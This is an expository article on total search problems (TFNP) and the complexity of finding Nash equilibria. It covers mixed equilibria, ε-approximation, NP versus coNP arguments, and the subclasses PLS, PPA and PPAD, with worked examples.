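# Total search problems (TFNP) and the complexity of computing Nash equilibria

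## Games, Nash equilibria and the size of an input

Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. TFNP is the class of search problems in which every input has a solution and a fast procedure can check any proposed solution. It includes factoring whole numbers into primes and many problems from topology, economics and cryptography. Its best-known problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has one.

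Nash's proof gives no fast way of finding an equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) reviewed half a century of algorithms for the problem and knew of none that is provably fast on every game. They thought this also mattered for economics, because economists use the equilibrium to predict what people will do: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market."

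### Payoff tables and equilibria

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and independently. A payoff table, or normal form, lists all the payoffs.

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses a small example. Alice and Bob each pick a restaurant for dinner. Alice prefers Italian food, Bob prefers Thai, and both would rather eat together than alone. Here are his payoffs, cut in half so that they lie between 0 and 1, with Alice's payoff first in each cell:

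| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Italian** | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: Thai** | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. Since the players randomise independently, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, and a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations, weighted by these probabilities. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium consists of one mixed strategy per player, each a best response to the rest.

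The restaurant game has two pure equilibria, one where both friends go Italian and one where both go Thai. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, whichever actions the players pick, at least one of them would do better by switching, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3.

Finding mixed equilibria relies mainly on the fact that the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. An average equals the maximum only if every action with positive weight attains the maximum. In an equilibrium, each player therefore uses only actions that are best responses, so all the actions a player uses earn the same amount. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the use of only best responses as a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium. The condition also makes equilibria easy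 to check. Only deviations to single actions need testing, because a player who can gain by deviating can gain by switching to some single action.

### The mixed equilibrium of the restaurant game

Suppose Alice chooses the Italian restaurant with probability p and Bob chooses it with probability q. In a Nash equilibrium where p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1, each player must be indifferent between the two restaurants.

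Alice earns q on average from Italian, since she gets 1 when Bob is there, and (1 − q)/2 from Thai. Setting these equal gives 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3. Bob earns p/2 from Italian and 1 − p from Thai, which gives p = 2/3. Each player's payoffs determine the other's probability. Each has an expected payoff of 1/3, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium, and they eat apart with probability 5/9.

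If the probabilities shift slightly, to p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, Italian earns Alice 0.3 and Thai earns her 0.35. Her mixed strategy earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.315, so she could gain 0.035 by always choosing Thai. Bob could gain the same amount by always choosing Italian. Their strategies are no longer best responses, but each earns within 0.035 of the best possible payoff against the other.

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The perturbed strategies form a 0.035-Nash equilibrium. Rounding the exact equilibrium to two decimals, p = 0.67 and q = 0.33, reduces the possible gain to 0.00335. In general, if Alice's probability is too high by δ and Bob's is too low by δ, each can gain δ + 1.5δ², so in this game ε is about as large as the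 error in the probabilities.

The player who can gain by changing strategy need not be the one who made the error. If p = 0.7 and Bob still plays exactly q = 1/3, Alice remains indifferent and loses nothing, but Bob could gain about 0.033 by changing his strategy.

Papers define "ε-Nash equilibrium" differently. Daskalakis and colleagues reserve it for a stricter condition, usually called a well-supported equilibrium, in which no player puts any probability on an action that earns more than ε less than their best one. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, Alice puts most of her probability on an action that is 0.05 worse than the alternative, so the pair needs ε = 0.05 under the stricter condition but only 0.035 under the looser one. The difference rarely matters in theory because, for a fixed number of players, Daskalakis and colleagues give a fast procedure that turns a loose equilibrium with error ε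 into a well-supported one with error of order √ε. From here on, "ε-Nash equilibrium" has the looser meaning.

A two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of modest length, but a three-player game may not. The simplified three-person poker game in Nash's own paper has only one equilibrium, which includes the probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. This number is irrational, so a computer that has to print its answer as a string of digits can only approximate it. Approximating in payoffs is also a weaker requirement than approximating an equilibrium itself, because an ε-Nash equilibrium can be far from every exact one.

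### Fast algorithms and checkable answers

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it takes at most n^k + k steps on every input of length n. Complexity theorists treat polynomial-time computation as feasible and anything slower as infeasible. This is a crude distinction, since n^100 steps are impractical, but it separates very different growth rates. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

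P is the class of decision problems (problems with a yes-or-no answer) that some algorithm solves in polynomial time (Cook 2022, *The P versus NP Problem*). Deciding whether a number is a perfect square is in P, because a good approximation to its square root is enough to answer the question.

NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a polynomial-time procedure can check. The usual example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The witness is a satisfying assignment, which may be hard to find but can be checked in a single pass through the list.

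coNP reverses the roles: here every "no" has a short witness. "Is this formula true under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, since one assignment that makes the formula false settles the matter. Some questions lie in both classes. Does 8,051 have a divisor greater than 1 and less than 90? Yes, and 83 is the witness. Does it have one less than 80? No, and the complete factorisation 83 × 97 proves it, because both factors are prime and a computer can verify that quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that 3-SAT is like this. They expect that some unsatisfiable lists of clauses have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable, which amounts to saying that NP and coNP differ.

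A search problem asks for the witness itself. For satisfiability, finding a witness takes little more work than deciding whether one exists. Cook describes a method that asks whether the formula is satisfiable, then sets the first variable to true and asks again, switches it to false if the answer is now "no", and goes on to the next variable. For a satisfiable formula with n variables, this finds a satisfying assignment in n + 1 yes-or-no questions. For other problems, searching appears to be harder than deciding. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a number is composite, but finding a nontrivial divisor is the factoring problem, and RSA encryption relies on factoring being hard.

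A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of A's inputs into inputs of B. For search problems, it also includes a fast translation of B's solutions back into solutions of A. If B has a polynomial-time algorithm, then so does A, because we can translate the input, solve B, and translate the solution back. The lecture slides *Search problems, and total search problems* (Goldberg, 2022) illustrate this with factoring in base 10 and base 2. A decimal number can be factored by converting it to binary, factoring it, and converting the factors back. The halved payoffs in the restaurant game are another example, since any ε-Nash equilibrium of the halved game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of Roughgarden's original.

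A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is complete for NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is still open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can take less than exponential time and still take far more than polynomial time.

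### What counts as the length of an input

All of these definitions measure time against the length of the input, which depends on how the input is written. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits in decimal and 20 bits in binary. This difference is harmless, because a decimal digit is worth about 3.3 bits however long the number is. The difference does matter for unary notation, which writes a number as that many strokes and so needs a million symbols here.

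Running time is measured against the length of the input, so whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time can depend on how the input is written. The simplest way to find a divisor of N is to try every number up to √N, which takes at most a thousand divisions for N = 1,000,000. This is polynomial time if N is written in unary, since the input is then a million symbols long. In binary the method takes exponential time, because every two extra bits double the number of trials, and a 200-digit number needs about 10^100 of them. Cook's definitions assume an alphabet of at least two symbols, and he remarks that P could equal NP for one-symbol alphabets and still differ from it in general.

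The accuracy ε is also part of the input, so the input's size depends on how ε is written. One can specify ε = 2^−20, roughly one part in a million, by writing the integer 1/ε = 1,048,576. This takes 21 bits in binary (a 1 followed by twenty 0s) and 1,048,576 symbols in unary. Halving ε adds one bit to the binary version and doubles the length of the unary one.

| Accuracy | Length in binary | Length in unary |
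|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 2^−20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 2^−100 | 101 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

An algorithm that takes 1/ε steps is therefore polynomial if the accuracy is written in unary and exponential if it is written in binary. To be polynomial in binary, an algorithm must produce each further digit of accuracy in a modest number of extra steps, as long division does. Daskalakis and colleagues write the accuracy in binary when they define the problem. For some kinds of game, the choice between unary and binary changes how hard the problem is.

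The rest of the input is the payoff table. With k players and n actions each, there are n^k combinations of actions and k payoffs for each combination, so the table has k × n^k entries. A game with two players and ten actions each has 200 entries. With two actions each, ten players need 10,240 entries and thirty players need about 32 billion. For a fixed number of players the table grows polynomially in n, but it grows exponentially in the number of players, even though a mixed strategy for every player consists of only k × n probabilities. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the input may therefore take an enormous number of steps when there are many players, because the table is so large.

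Games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others are called graphical games, and they have shorter descriptions. For example, suppose 100 players are arranged in a ring, each has two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their two neighbours. Eight numbers per player, or 800 in all, describe this game, while its full payoff table would have about 10^32 entries.

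Finding an equilibrium is difficult even with two players, when the payoff table is small. Given the set of actions that each player uses with positive probability, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, finds the probabilities in polynomial time. The difficulty is in finding these sets. A player with 50 actions has 2^50 − 1 possible sets, so a game between two such players has about 10^30 pairs of sets, although its payoff table has only 5,000 entries.

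Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy by comparison. Given the table and a mixed strategy for each player, a computer calculates what each player earns and what each of their actions would earn, and accepts if no player could gain more than ε by switching to another action. An ε-Nash equilibrium is therefore a witness in the same sense as a satisfying assignment for 3-SAT. But a 3-SAT formula may have no satisfying assignment, whereas every game has an equilibrium, so the only question left is how hard it is to find one.

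## 1951 to 1991: from Nash's existence theorem to the class TFNP

Nash's 1951 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium starts from an arbitrary choice of mixed strategies, one per player, and a rule for adjusting them. For each action, the rule computes a gain: the amount by which the action would earn more than the player's current strategy, or zero if it would earn less. The action's new probability is

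(old probability + gain of this action) / (1 + sum of the player's gains).

At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, any choice of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Every player uses at least one action that earns no more than their average, since an average cannot be smaller than all the numbers in it. This action has gain zero, so the rule divides its probability by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains. The probability stays the same only if that sum is zero, which means no action offers the player any gain.

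The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of the rule, the points that it maps to themselves. The rule is continuous, and the possible choices of mixed strategies form a region that is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a region to itself has a fixed point, so every finite game has an equilibrium.

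Brouwer's theorem does not give the location of the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly sometimes leads to it. In the restaurant game, one application moves p = 0.7 and q = 0.3 to about 0.676 and 0.324, closer to the equilibrium at 2/3 and 1/3. Repeated application fails in matching pennies, where Alice and Bob each show a coin, Alice earns 1 if the coins match and Bob earns 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2. If Alice starts at 0.51 and Bob at 0.5, their strategies circle the equilibrium, and at first their distance from it grows by roughly a tenth with each application.

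### NP-complete questions about equilibria

The first hardness results concerned equilibria with some extra property. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that for two-player games it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given payoff. Deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is also NP-complete.

Their proof uses cliques. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined, and a clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. Deciding whether a graph with n vertices has a clique of size k is NP-complete. Gilboa and Zemel turn the graph into a game in which each player can name a vertex. When both do, each earns 1 if the two vertices are joined, 1 + 1/(nk) if they are the same, and 0 otherwise. A player can instead bet on which vertex the other will name. A correct bet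 earns k and makes the other player lose nk², while a wrong one earns nothing.

If the graph has a clique of size k, both players can name each of its vertices with probability 1/k. They pick the same vertex with probability 1/k, so each earns 1 + 1/(nk²). A bet would win with probability 1/k and earn only 1 on average, so neither player gains by deviating.

Conversely, any equilibrium in which both players earn at least 1 + 1/(nk²) gives a clique. If a player named some vertex with probability much greater than 1/k, the other would gain by betting on it, so each player names at least k vertices. But naming a vertex earns enough only if the other player names the same one with probability at least 1/k. Both must therefore name the same k vertices with probability 1/k each, and every two of these vertices must be joined for the payoff to be high enough.

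To reduce the clique problem to the question of whether a game has a second equilibrium, Gilboa and Zemel give each player an extra action that guarantees whoever plays it a payoff of 1 + 1/(nk²). If only one player plays it, the other loses nk². The game always has an equilibrium in which both players play it, and it has another exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

Conitzer and Sandholm later obtained similar results from a single reduction in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*. They also showed that counting a game's equilibria is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

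The question "Does this game have an equilibrium?" cannot be NP-complete, because a reduction from 3-SAT would have to map unsatisfiable formulas to games without an equilibrium, and there are no such games. Gilboa and Zemel called this question trivial, and noted that their results do not show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard. They cited a 1988 report by Nimrod Megiddo, who had shown that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. They left the case of more players open.

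### The definition of TFNP

Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991), in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity*, introduced a class for search problems that always have a solution. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs of Existence*, defines it through a relation R(x, y), which holds when y is a solution for the input x. There are three conditions:

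1. Solutions are short. For some fixed number c, R(x, y) holds only if the length of y is at most the length of x to the power c.
2. Solutions are easy to check. A polynomial-time algorithm decides, given x and y, whether R(x, y) holds.
3. Solutions always exist. For every x there is a y such that R(x, y) holds.

FNP is the class of search problems that satisfy the first two conditions. An algorithm for such a problem must return a solution if there is one and "no" otherwise. TFNP, short for "total functions in NP", is the class of problems that satisfy all three. FP is the class of TFNP problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

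Factoring meets the conditions. The input x is a whole number N greater than 1, and y is the list of its prime factors, which has at most about twice as many bits as N. A computer can check the list by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. Nobody had a polynomial-time primality test in 1991, but Vaughan Pratt had shown in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime, and y could include these proofs. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test in 2004. The third condition holds because every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes.

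The problem "Find a divisor of N that is greater than 1 and less than 80" meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because some numbers, such as 8,051 = 83 × 97, have no such divisor. Accepting "there is none" as a solution would satisfy the third condition, but the second would then require that a computer can check that answer quickly. For divisors, a computer can do this using the complete factorisation of N, but nobody knows a similar witness for unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas.

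### Two players: exact equilibria are short

Finding a Nash equilibrium satisfies the second and third conditions, because a proposed equilibrium is easy to check and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. It remains to show that some equilibrium is short enough to write down.

Suppose Alice and Bob have n actions each, and the payoffs are whole numbers between −B and B. (Fractions can be cleared by multiplying all payoffs by a common denominator, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.) Take any equilibrium and fix the set of actions that each player uses. The unknowns are Bob's n probabilities and Alice's expected payoff v, and they must satisfy the following conditions:

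- Bob's probabilities are at least 0, add up to 1, and are 0 outside his set.
- Every action in Alice's set earns her exactly v.
- Every other action earns her at most v.

Alice's expected payoff from an action is a sum of fixed payoffs weighted by Bob's probabilities, so all of these conditions are linear. The solutions form a bounded region with flat sides. At a corner of this region, n + 1 of the conditions hold with equality and determine the n + 1 unknowns. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a quotient of two determinants. Each determinant is a sum of at most (n + 1)! products of n + 1 coefficients, so it is no larger than (n + 1)! × B^(n+1) and has at most about (n + 1) × log₂((n + 1)B) bits.

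The same argument gives Alice's probabilities. Some actions in the fixed sets may have probability 0 at the corner, but the players still use only best responses, so the result is an equilibrium. With ten actions each and payoffs up to 100, the numerators and denominators have at most 99 bits. In the restaurant game, doubling the payoffs makes them whole numbers. The determinants for Bob's probability of choosing Italian are then 1 and 3, so q = 1/3.

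Gilboa and Zemel used this argument to show that their questions about high payoffs and the actions used in two-player games belong to NP. The same argument puts the search for an exact equilibrium of a two-player game in TFNP.

### Three or more players: rounding an equilibrium

Some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so the problem must be to find an ε-Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues take as input a payoff table and a whole number A in binary, and set ε = 1/A. Suppose the game has k players with n actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1. Rounding the probabilities of an exact equilibrium to multiples of 1/M, for a suitable whole number M, gives a short witness.

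Rounding every probability down to a multiple of 1/M leaves each player's total short of 1 by k/M, where k is a whole number no larger than the number of that player's probabilities that changed. Raising k of the changed probabilities by 1/M each brings the total back to 1. Each probability has then moved by less than 1/M, and any that were 0 are still 0.

An action's expected payoff is an average over what the other players do. We can replace their old strategies with the rounded ones, one player at a time. Each replacement changes up to n weights in an average of numbers between 0 and 1, and each weight changes by less than 1/M, so the average changes by less than n/M. After all k − 1 replacements, the expected payoff has changed by less than (k − 1)n/M.

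Before the rounding, every action in use was a best response. The rounding changes the payoff of any action by at most (k − 1)n/M and brings no new actions into use, so no player can gain more than 2(k − 1)n/M by deviating, which is less than 2kn/M.

The rounded strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium whenever M is at least 2kn/ε. Each probability then needs only about log₂(2kn/ε) bits, which is m + log₂(2kn) for ε = 2^−m. The witness length grows linearly with the number of bits in 1/ε, so the problem satisfies the first condition even if the input gives ε in binary.

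With three players, ten actions each and ε = 2^−20, 2kn is 60, so M must be at least 60 × 2^20 = 62,914,560. The next power of two is 2^26, so 26 binary digits after the point are enough for each probability. The 30 probabilities take 780 bits, while the payoff table has 3,000 entries. For ε = 2^−100, the witness grows to 3,180 bits. Daskalakis and colleagues use a finer grid, whose step is ε divided by the product of 2k and the largest sum of any player's payoffs. For ε = 2^−20, that could take 33 digits per probability, and the witness would still be short at 990 bits.

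The rounding starts from an exact equilibrium, so it does not help find one. A computer could instead try every grid point, but this example has more than 10^194 of them.

### Why these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard

Finding a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula is FNP-complete. If some problem in TFNP were also FNP-complete, NP would equal coNP.

To see why, let R be such a problem. Then 3-SAT reduces to R through two fast procedures, f and g. The procedure f turns a formula φ into an input f(φ) of R, and g turns any solution of f(φ) back into an answer for φ. If φ is satisfiable, g must produce a satisfying assignment from every solution of f(φ).

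Now let φ be unsatisfiable. R is total, so f(φ) still has a solution y, and y is a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable. To check the proof, a computer works out f(φ), confirms that y is a solution, applies g, and sees that the result does not satisfy φ. If φ were satisfiable, the result would satisfy it. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof, which would put 3-SAT in coNP. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, so all of NP would lie in coNP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion.

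If finding an ε-Nash equilibrium were FNP-complete, for example, one could prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment by giving an equilibrium of a certain game. The argument also covers reductions that solve R on several inputs, one after another, because the witness can list all the solutions they use.

Goldberg's slides *NP search problems, and total search problems* (2019) include the converse. If NP = coNP, unsatisfiable formulas have short witnesses, so "find a satisfying assignment or a witness that there is none" is an FNP-complete problem in TFNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) still gives the theorem as the reason to look for other evidence that total search problems are hard.

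### TFNP and NP ∩ coNP

The divisor problem became total once a proof that there is no divisor also counted as a solution. The same change turns any decision problem in NP ∩ coNP into a total search problem. Every input has a witness for either "yes" or "no", and the task is to find one. The class of search problems that arise in this way is called F(NP ∩ coNP).

All of these problems are in TFNP, since their witnesses are short and easy to check. Conversely, for any problem R in TFNP, consider whether an input x has a solution. The answer is always "yes", and every solution is a witness for it. No input needs a witness for "no", so this question is in NP ∩ coNP, and its search problem is R. Hence TFNP = F(NP ∩ coNP).

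If polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in TFNP, P would equal NP ∩ coNP. Buss (2012) gives a short proof in *Total NP Functions I*. Every instance of a decision problem in NP ∩ coNP has a witness for either "yes" or "no", so finding a witness is a TFNP problem, and the witness found shows which answer is correct. Papadimitriou lists other consequences of TFNP = FP, including fast algorithms for factoring and for finding Brouwer fixed points.

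Nobody has proved that P = NP ∩ coNP would imply TFNP = FP. P = NP ∩ coNP would make factoring solvable in polynomial time, because each number has only one prime factorisation. Deciding whether the fifth bit of that factorisation is 1 is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, with the factorisation as the witness for either answer, and an algorithm could find the factorisation bit by bit. This method does not work for finding equilibria, because a game can have several with different fifth bits.

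We cannot yet prove outright that some problem in TFNP is hard, because a proof that TFNP differs from FP would also prove P ≠ NP (Robere's 2026 slides, *Total Search Problems, Logic, and Proof Complexity*). If P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms can find witnesses for every problem in FNP, including those in TFNP.

### Why TFNP seems to have no complete problems

Finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. A proof that it is at least as hard as every other problem in TFNP would be another kind of evidence that it is hard, but nobody has found any problem that is complete for TFNP.

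In one complete problem for FNP, the input is a checking program, a string x, and a time limit t in unary, and the task is to find a y that the program accepts for x within t steps. Any problem in FNP reduces to this one, with its own checking program as part of the input. The same construction for TFNP would have to allow only programs that accept some y for every x, and no algorithm can recognise such programs.

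No algorithm can tell, for every checker, whether it is total, meaning that every input has a solution. For any program H, we can build a checker that takes an input x and a proposed solution y, runs H for as many steps as x has symbols, and accepts y if H has not stopped by then. If H never stops, every input has a solution. If H stops after 1,000 steps, no input longer than 1,000 symbols has one. An algorithm that could tell whether any checker is total could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

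Papadimitriou calls classes like TFNP "semantic" because membership depends on how a program behaves on all inputs, which nobody can verify by examining the program's text. FNP is "syntactic" because one can list programs for all its problems by attaching to each program a clock that stops it after a fixed polynomial number of steps.

This obstacle does not rule out a complete problem, since a cleverer construction might avoid it. One idea is to require a proof of totality. The construction uses a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms about whole numbers whose proofs a computer can check, and assumes that the theory proves only true statements. The input now consists of a checking program with a clock, a proof in the theory that the program accepts some y for every x, and a string x. This problem is in TFNP, and every problem that the theory proves total reduces to it. If there were a theory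 for which every TFNP problem reduced to a problem it proves total, TFNP would have a complete problem. Conversely, if a complete problem exists, adding its totality to the axioms produces such a theory. *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (2019) lists both statements.

Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that TFNP has no complete problem. This would mean that every theory misses some total search problem, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that every sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove some true statement. Pudlák writes that researchers in proof complexity believe the conjecture, but acknowledges that such conjectures have no formal supporting evidence.

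Nobody has proved that TFNP lacks complete problems, although Daskalakis and colleagues describe semantic classes as "known to be devoid of complete problems". A proof would also show that NP ≠ coNP, because TFNP has a complete problem if NP = coNP.

Results about oracles suggest that it is difficult to prove either that TFNP has a complete problem or that it has none. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a fixed kind of question in one step, and many proofs in complexity theory remain valid when all algorithms may consult the same oracle. *Complete Disjoint coNP-Pairs but no Complete Total Polynomial Search Problems* (2019) constructs an oracle for which TFNP has no complete problem. *An Oracle with no UP-Complete Sets, but NP=PSPACE* (2024) constructs one for which NP equals PSPACE, the class of decision problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Swapping "yes" and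 "no" answers leaves PSPACE unchanged, so with this second oracle NP = coNP and TFNP has a complete problem. A proof that remains valid with every oracle therefore cannot settle the question.

Researchers have instead studied subclasses of TFNP that group problems by the reason a solution exists. Each of the standard subclasses has complete problems.

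## 1988 to 1994: classes defined by the reason a solution exists

Every known problem in TFNP has a proof that solutions exist, and many of these proofs use the same few facts about finite sets and graphs. Papadimitriou proposed grouping total search problems by these facts. Each fact is turned into a search problem, and the corresponding class contains every total search problem that reduces to that one.

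For such a problem to be hard, a short input must describe a huge object. A Boolean circuit, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes output bits from input bits, can do this. A circuit with 300 input bits may have only a few thousand gates, yet it determines an output for each of the 2^300 possible inputs. If each input is a vertex of a graph and the output gives that vertex's neighbours, the circuit describes a graph too large to write out.

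The search problem that defines a class is complete for it by definition. Every input to that problem has a solution, whatever circuits it contains, because the underlying fact holds for all finite graphs. This avoids the obstacle to finding a complete problem for all of TFNP, which is that no algorithm can decide which checkers are total.

| Class | Full name | Fact that guarantees a solution |
|---|---|---|
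| PLS | polynomial local search | Every finite directed graph without cycles has a vertex with no outgoing edge. |
| PPA | polynomial parity argument | Every finite graph has an even number of vertices with an odd number of edges. |
| PPAD | polynomial parity argument, directed | A finite directed path with one end has another. |
| PPADS | the same, with S for "sink" | A finite directed path that starts somewhere also stops somewhere. |
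| PPP | polynomial pigeonhole principle | If N + 1 pigeons sit in N holes, two share a hole. |
| PWPP | polynomial weak pigeonhole principle | If 2N pigeons sit in N holes, two share a hole. |

### Local search and PLS

*How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined the earliest of these classes. Local search is a common method for hard optimisation problems. To find a short tour through a list of cities, for example, one starts with any tour, replaces two of its edges with two others whenever this shortens the tour, and stops when no such change helps. The result is a local optimum, which may not be the shortest tour.

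A question from Donald Knuth prompted the paper. He wanted to choose columns from a matrix A, which has more columns than rows, to form an invertible square matrix B so that every entry of B⁻¹A lies between −1 and 1. By Cramer's rule, replacing one column of B with another column of A multiplies the determinant by one of these entries, so the condition holds as soon as no single replacement makes the determinant larger in absolute value. Knuth's problem therefore requires only a local optimum, while finding the largest determinant is NP-hard.

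A problem in PLS has three polynomial-time algorithms. One produces a starting solution, another computes the cost of any solution, and the third either finds a better neighbour of a solution or reports that there is none. If we draw an arrow from each solution to the better neighbour that the third algorithm finds, the cost improves along every arrow. The arrows therefore never form a cycle, so some solution has no outgoing arrow and is a local optimum.

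*On TFNP Classes* (Ishizuka, 2022) gives a canonical problem with two circuits. One circuit, f, maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, and the other, p, assigns a whole number to each string. The task is to find a string x with p(x) ≥ p(f(x)). A string that maximizes p is always a solution. Johnson and colleagues used the problem Flip, which asks for an input to a circuit such that changing any single bit does not lower the output, read as a binary number. They also proved completeness for a practical problem: dividing the vertices of a weighted graph into two halves so that the Kernighan–Lin heuristic, which swaps vertices between the halves in long sequences, cannot improve the division.

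A PLS problem accepts any local optimum as an answer, whereas finding the particular one that the search reaches can be NP-hard. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, the solutions are the 2^n assignments to the variables of a formula, read as binary numbers. An assignment that satisfies the formula has cost 0, and any other assignment s has cost s. The only neighbour of s is s − 1, so a search that starts at 2^n − 1 counts down until it reaches a satisfying assignment or 0. If the all-zeros assignment does not satisfy the formula, the search reaches 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so predicting where it stops is NP-hard. But 0 is always a local optimum, so an algorithm can return it without searching.

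### Parity and PPA

The degree of a vertex is the number of edges at it. Each edge adds 2 to the sum of all degrees, so the number of vertices with odd degree is even. A graph with one such vertex must therefore have another.

Papadimitriou explains the search for it with chess. Suppose you have played an odd number of games in your life, and everybody remembers all their games. Then some other person has also played an odd number. To find such a person, you can have every player pair their first game with their second, their third with their fourth, and so on. This leaves a game unpaired only for a player with an odd number of games, and it is that player's last. You start by visiting the opponent from your last game. If that game has a partner in the opponent's list, you go to the other player in the partner game, and continue in the same way. The walk stops only when it reaches an unpaired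 game, which means you have found another player with an odd number of games. It may take about as many steps as there have been games of chess.

Because the walk treats each pair of games as a separate stop with at most two connections, graphs of high degree make the search no harder, and the canonical problem, Leaf, can use graphs of degree at most two. Its circuit lists up to two neighbours for every n-bit string, and two strings share an edge if each lists the other. The string 00…0 is supposed to have exactly one edge, and the task is to find another string with exactly one. If 00…0 does not have exactly one edge, it is itself a solution. PPA contains the total search problems that reduce to Leaf. If vertices could have up to three edges, another vertex with exactly one edge might not exist, and Papadimitriou notes that the resulting class is all of FNP.

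One natural problem in PPA is to find a second Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits each vertex once, given a first one in a graph where every vertex has three neighbours. A second cycle exists because Smith proved that the number of Hamiltonian cycles through any given edge is even. One can find it by first deleting an edge xy of the known cycle, which leaves a path from x to y. Besides x and the vertex before y on the path, y has a third neighbour, w. Adding the edge yw and deleting the edge that leads from w towards y gives a new path through all the vertices, which starts at x and ends at a different vertex. The algorithm repeats this step from each new endpoint, without ever having a choice or revisiting a path, until the path ends at y again. Restoring the edge xy then gives a new Hamiltonian cycle. The number of steps can be exponential.

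Papadimitriou suspected that this problem is complete for PPA, as necklace splitting is now known to be. In necklace splitting, two thieves want to divide a necklace so that each gets half the beads of every colour. If there are k colours and an even number of beads of each, k cuts are always enough. For example, if the beads are red, red, red, red, blue, blue, the thieves can cut after the second and fifth beads. One takes the middle piece and the other takes both ends, so each gets two red beads and one blue. Papadimitriou placed necklace splitting in PPAD. Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg proved in 2018 and 2019 that it is PPA-complete, so it can belong to PPAD only if the two classes are equal.

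### End-of-Line and PPAD

PPAD uses directed graphs in which every vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The canonical PPAD problem, End-of-Line, takes as input two circuits, S and P, which compute a successor and a predecessor for every n-bit string. There is an edge from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The string 00…0 has an outgoing edge and no incoming one, and the task is to find any other vertex with exactly one edge.

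Here is an instance with three bits. A circuit that returns its own input indicates that there is no successor or no predecessor.

| x | S(x) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 111 | 010 |
| 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 000 |
| 110 | 111 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 010 |

The path from 000 goes to 101, because S(000) = 101 and P(101) = 000. It continues to 011 and then to 110. There is no edge from 110 to 111, because S(110) = 111 but P(111) = 010. The path ends at 110, which is a valid answer.

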